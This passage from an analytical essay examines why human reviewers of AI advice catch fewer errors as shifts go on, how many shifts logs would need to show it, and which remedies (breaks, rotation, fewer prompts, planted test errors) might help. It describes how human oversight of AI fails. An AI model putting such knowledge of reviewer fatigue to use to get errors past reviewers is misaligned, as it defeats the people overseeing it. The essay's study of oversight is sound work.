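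The fall from 70% to 50% is also an assumption, and the evidence is consistent with much smaller or larger falls. British mammogram readers' odds of detecting a cancer fell by an estimated 8% over 200 cases, which would lower a 70% catch rate only to 68%. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but 5% after 50 or more prompts. The same proportional change in the odds would lower a 70% catch rate to about 37%.

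### Why logs rarely settle the matter

A single shift shows almost nothing about a reviewer's catch rate. If each shift contains 8 errors, a reviewer who always has a 70% chance of catching each one will miss none on about one shift in 17 and four or more on about one in five.

A department could instead compare the first and last quarters of many shifts. In the example of falling scrutiny, the catch rate averages 67.5% in the first two hours and 52.5% in the last two. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of errors needed in each quarter is

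n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.675 × 0.325 + 0.525 × 0.475) ÷ (0.675 − 0.525)² ≈ 163

Each quarter of a shift contains only two errors, so the comparison takes about 82 shifts, or 16 weeks of one person's full-time work. During those weeks the developer may update the AI, and the reviewer will learn more about its weaknesses. If the catch rate fell only from 70% to 68%, the comparison would need more than 7,000 shifts. Laboratory studies have the same difficulty. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that vigilance tests are less reliable than faster tests because rare targets produce so few responses.

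Finding the errors that the reviewer approved would also require an independent expert to check all 100 recommendations from the two quarters of each shift, about 8,200 in total.

Combining the records of 20 reviewers would collect 82 shifts in about a week, but decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number from different people. When Andersson and colleagues planned their study of Swedish nurses, they allowed for this by dividing the sample size by

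1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of decisions from each person and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike those decisions are. They assumed an ICC of 0.05. With about eight errors per reviewer in each quarter, the divisor is 1.35, which raises the requirement from 163 errors to about 220 and from 82 shifts to 110. Comparing reviewers with themselves removes stable differences in skill, though not differences in how quickly they tire.

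A log of approvals alone would be far less useful. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations throughout the shift. The acceptance rate would rise from 92.5% in the first quarter to 93.1% in the last, and detecting that rise would take about 580 shifts. Even then, a slightly lower error rate late in the shift could explain it.

A supervisor could shorten the comparison by planting test errors. With five in the first quarter of each shift and five in the last, 33 shifts would provide enough errors, and nobody would need to search the approved recommendations for mistakes. The supervisor could assign the test errors to the two quarters at random so that the harder ones were not concentrated at the end of the shift.

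### Whether decision fatigue makes review reflexive

Recent writing on AI agents often treats decision fatigue as an established fact. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) claim that repeated approval requests cause decision fatigue, which erodes scrutiny "until review becomes reflexive". They call this one of several well-studied mechanisms.

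The many studies of decision fatigue have conflicting results, and the most carefully controlled field study found no clear effect. The pattern that Reid and colleagues describe fits habituation at least as well as decision fatigue, since it depends on repeated requests and not on how demanding each decision is. The difference matters in practice because rest should relieve fatigue but do little to reverse habituation built up over months.

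*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, which the paper similarly attributes to decision fatigue without measuring how tired anyone was. A rested user could also decide that answering hundreds of prompts was not worth the time, as theories in which people weigh effort against reward would predict. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files, so even an alert user could not have made an informed decision.

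*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. This explanation best fits the evidence. Participants in the study said they gave up reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or sheer volume. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, AI users said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the task did not interest them. Some also said they had stopped checking without noticing it at the time, so people's own explanations may be incomplete.

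Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is the closest to direct evidence that scrutiny falls during AI review. But even testers who saw the command near the start of the session approved it about 83% of the time, so most of the failure was present before the later decline, whatever caused it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because people who rely on AI for months lose the skills they need to check it. Records of single shifts cannot be used to test for this loss of skill, since a reviewer who had lost it would miss as many errors at 9 a.m. as at 5 p.m.

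### Which remedies match which mechanism

Mitchell et al. and Reid et al. propose many ways to help reviewers keep scrutinizing AI advice. The table shows which causes of reduced scrutiny the main proposals could address and how much evidence supports each proposal.

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Evidence from other work | Direct test with people reviewing AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Costlier effort, vigilance loss | Less fatigue, no clear gain in performance | None known |
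| Rotation | Costlier effort, vigilance loss | Common in airports, but its separate effect is unknown | None known |
| Shorter shifts or sessions | Costlier effort, vigilance loss | May help when workload is high | None known |
| Fewer prompts | Habituation, workload | Indirect evidence from clinical alerts | Simulation only |
| Planted errors | Complacency, vigilance loss | People find more targets when targets are less rare | Used to measure scrutiny, not to improve it |

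#### Breaks

Short breaks make people feel less tired, but the evidence that they improve accuracy is weak. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks of up to ten minutes, combined 22 samples totaling 2,335 people. Breaks reduced fatigue (d = 0.35), but their effect on performance was smaller and uncertain (d = 0.16, interval −0.04 to 0.37). After demanding mental tasks, the estimated effect on performance was slightly negative (d = −0.09, interval −0.39 to 0.20).

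Breaks may still help reviewers despite these figures. In 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also had a break or free time, so the studies often compared one kind of break with another. Longer breaks were associated with better performance, and the Scottish nurses' referrals fell after breaks that typically lasted about 25 minutes.

#### Shorter sessions and rotation

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or change tasks. Buser and colleagues report that the limit did not come from research on X-ray inspection and probably derives from laboratory studies of vigilance.

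A trial randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or to keep to the usual 20. Those allowed longer sessions found a steady share of inserted threats over time at low and average workloads, but a declining share at high workloads. However, they could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. The trial therefore supports flexible limits more than compulsory hour-long sessions.

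Breaks made little difference to performance in an earlier simulation too. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that officers who worked for an hour without a break performed as well as those who rested every 20 minutes, but reported more distress.

Shorter shifts would help modestly in the worked example. If two people each reviewed 100 recommendations in four hours, each person's catch rate would fall only from 70% to 60%, and together they would miss 2.8 errors instead of 3.2. A lunch break that fully restored one person's scrutiny would have the same effect. Neither change would help if the decline came from trust in the AI, unless the second reviewer trusted it less.

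Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This could preserve skills and provide variety, but they cite no trial in which it improved the review of AI output. Airport records cannot supply the missing evidence, because screeners normally rotate, so there is seldom an unrotated group for comparison.

#### Fewer prompts and lower workloads

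Several companies want to send people only the decisions that most need human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. This would reduce habituation and workload, but its value depends on how well the software identifies those actions.

Suppose software automatically approves 120 of the 200 recommendations in the example, including one of the 8 errors. The reviewer now has six minutes for each of the remaining 80, 7 of which are wrong. To stop as many errors as before, 5.6 on average, the reviewer would have to catch 80% of them instead of 70%. That seems achievable with more than twice the time for each recommendation. But if the software approved three errors, the reviewer could catch at most 5, and more errors would get through than before.

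*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In the simulation, sending every action for approval was less safe than sending only some, but the rate of fatigue was assumed, not measured in people. When hospitals remove unhelpful alerts, override rates can fall even if clinicians pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. A company that filters AI advice before review should therefore judge the filter by the errors that get through.

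Filtering alerts can also make complacency worse. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose that a submarine's cyber-defence software show operators fewer minor alerts when they are busy. They acknowledge that this could teach operators to approve whatever remains, so they also propose sending some routine cases for compulsory review. Their central claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that conditions on the submarine predict how well people review.

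Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of reviews per person and adding staff or slowing the AI when demand exceeds the cap. They do not say what the cap should be, but they propose a useful test of workload in which experts with plenty of time re-examine past cases and the organisation compares their findings with what reviewers catch at normal speed. Giving the same reviewers the cases at both speeds would be better still, since experts may catch more because of their skill rather than the extra time.

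#### Planted errors

According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports insert fake threats into X-ray images to make targets less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. All three could help with AI review. Reviewers stay more vigilant when errors are less rare, and learning about a missed error gives a complacent reviewer a reason to resume checking.

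FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes supporting experiments with simulated video surveillance. People missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and a smaller share when threats were more frequent. However, finding more simulated threats does not necessarily mean finding more real ones.

Missing a single planted error is also a poor reason to send a reviewer on a break, though Mitchell and colleagues propose using planted errors this way. A fresh reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors misses three in ten. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to 50%, the reviewer misses five in ten, which is only 1.7 times as many. A supervisor who ordered a break after every miss would often interrupt people who were working normally.

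Too many test errors would change the behaviour they are meant to measure. With five in the first quarter of a shift, 7 of that quarter's 55 recommendations would be wrong, or 13% instead of 4%, and reviewers might become more suspicious of sound advice. The supervisor therefore needs to record false rejections as well. Latscha and colleagues had no record of false alarms, so even with 642,035 inserted images they could not tell whether screeners had become less able to recognise threats or only less willing to report them.

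If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software must also stop it before it reaches a patient or a working system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. A trial could address that concern by giving planted errors and feedback to a random half of the reviewers and comparing how many of the AI's real errors each half caught.
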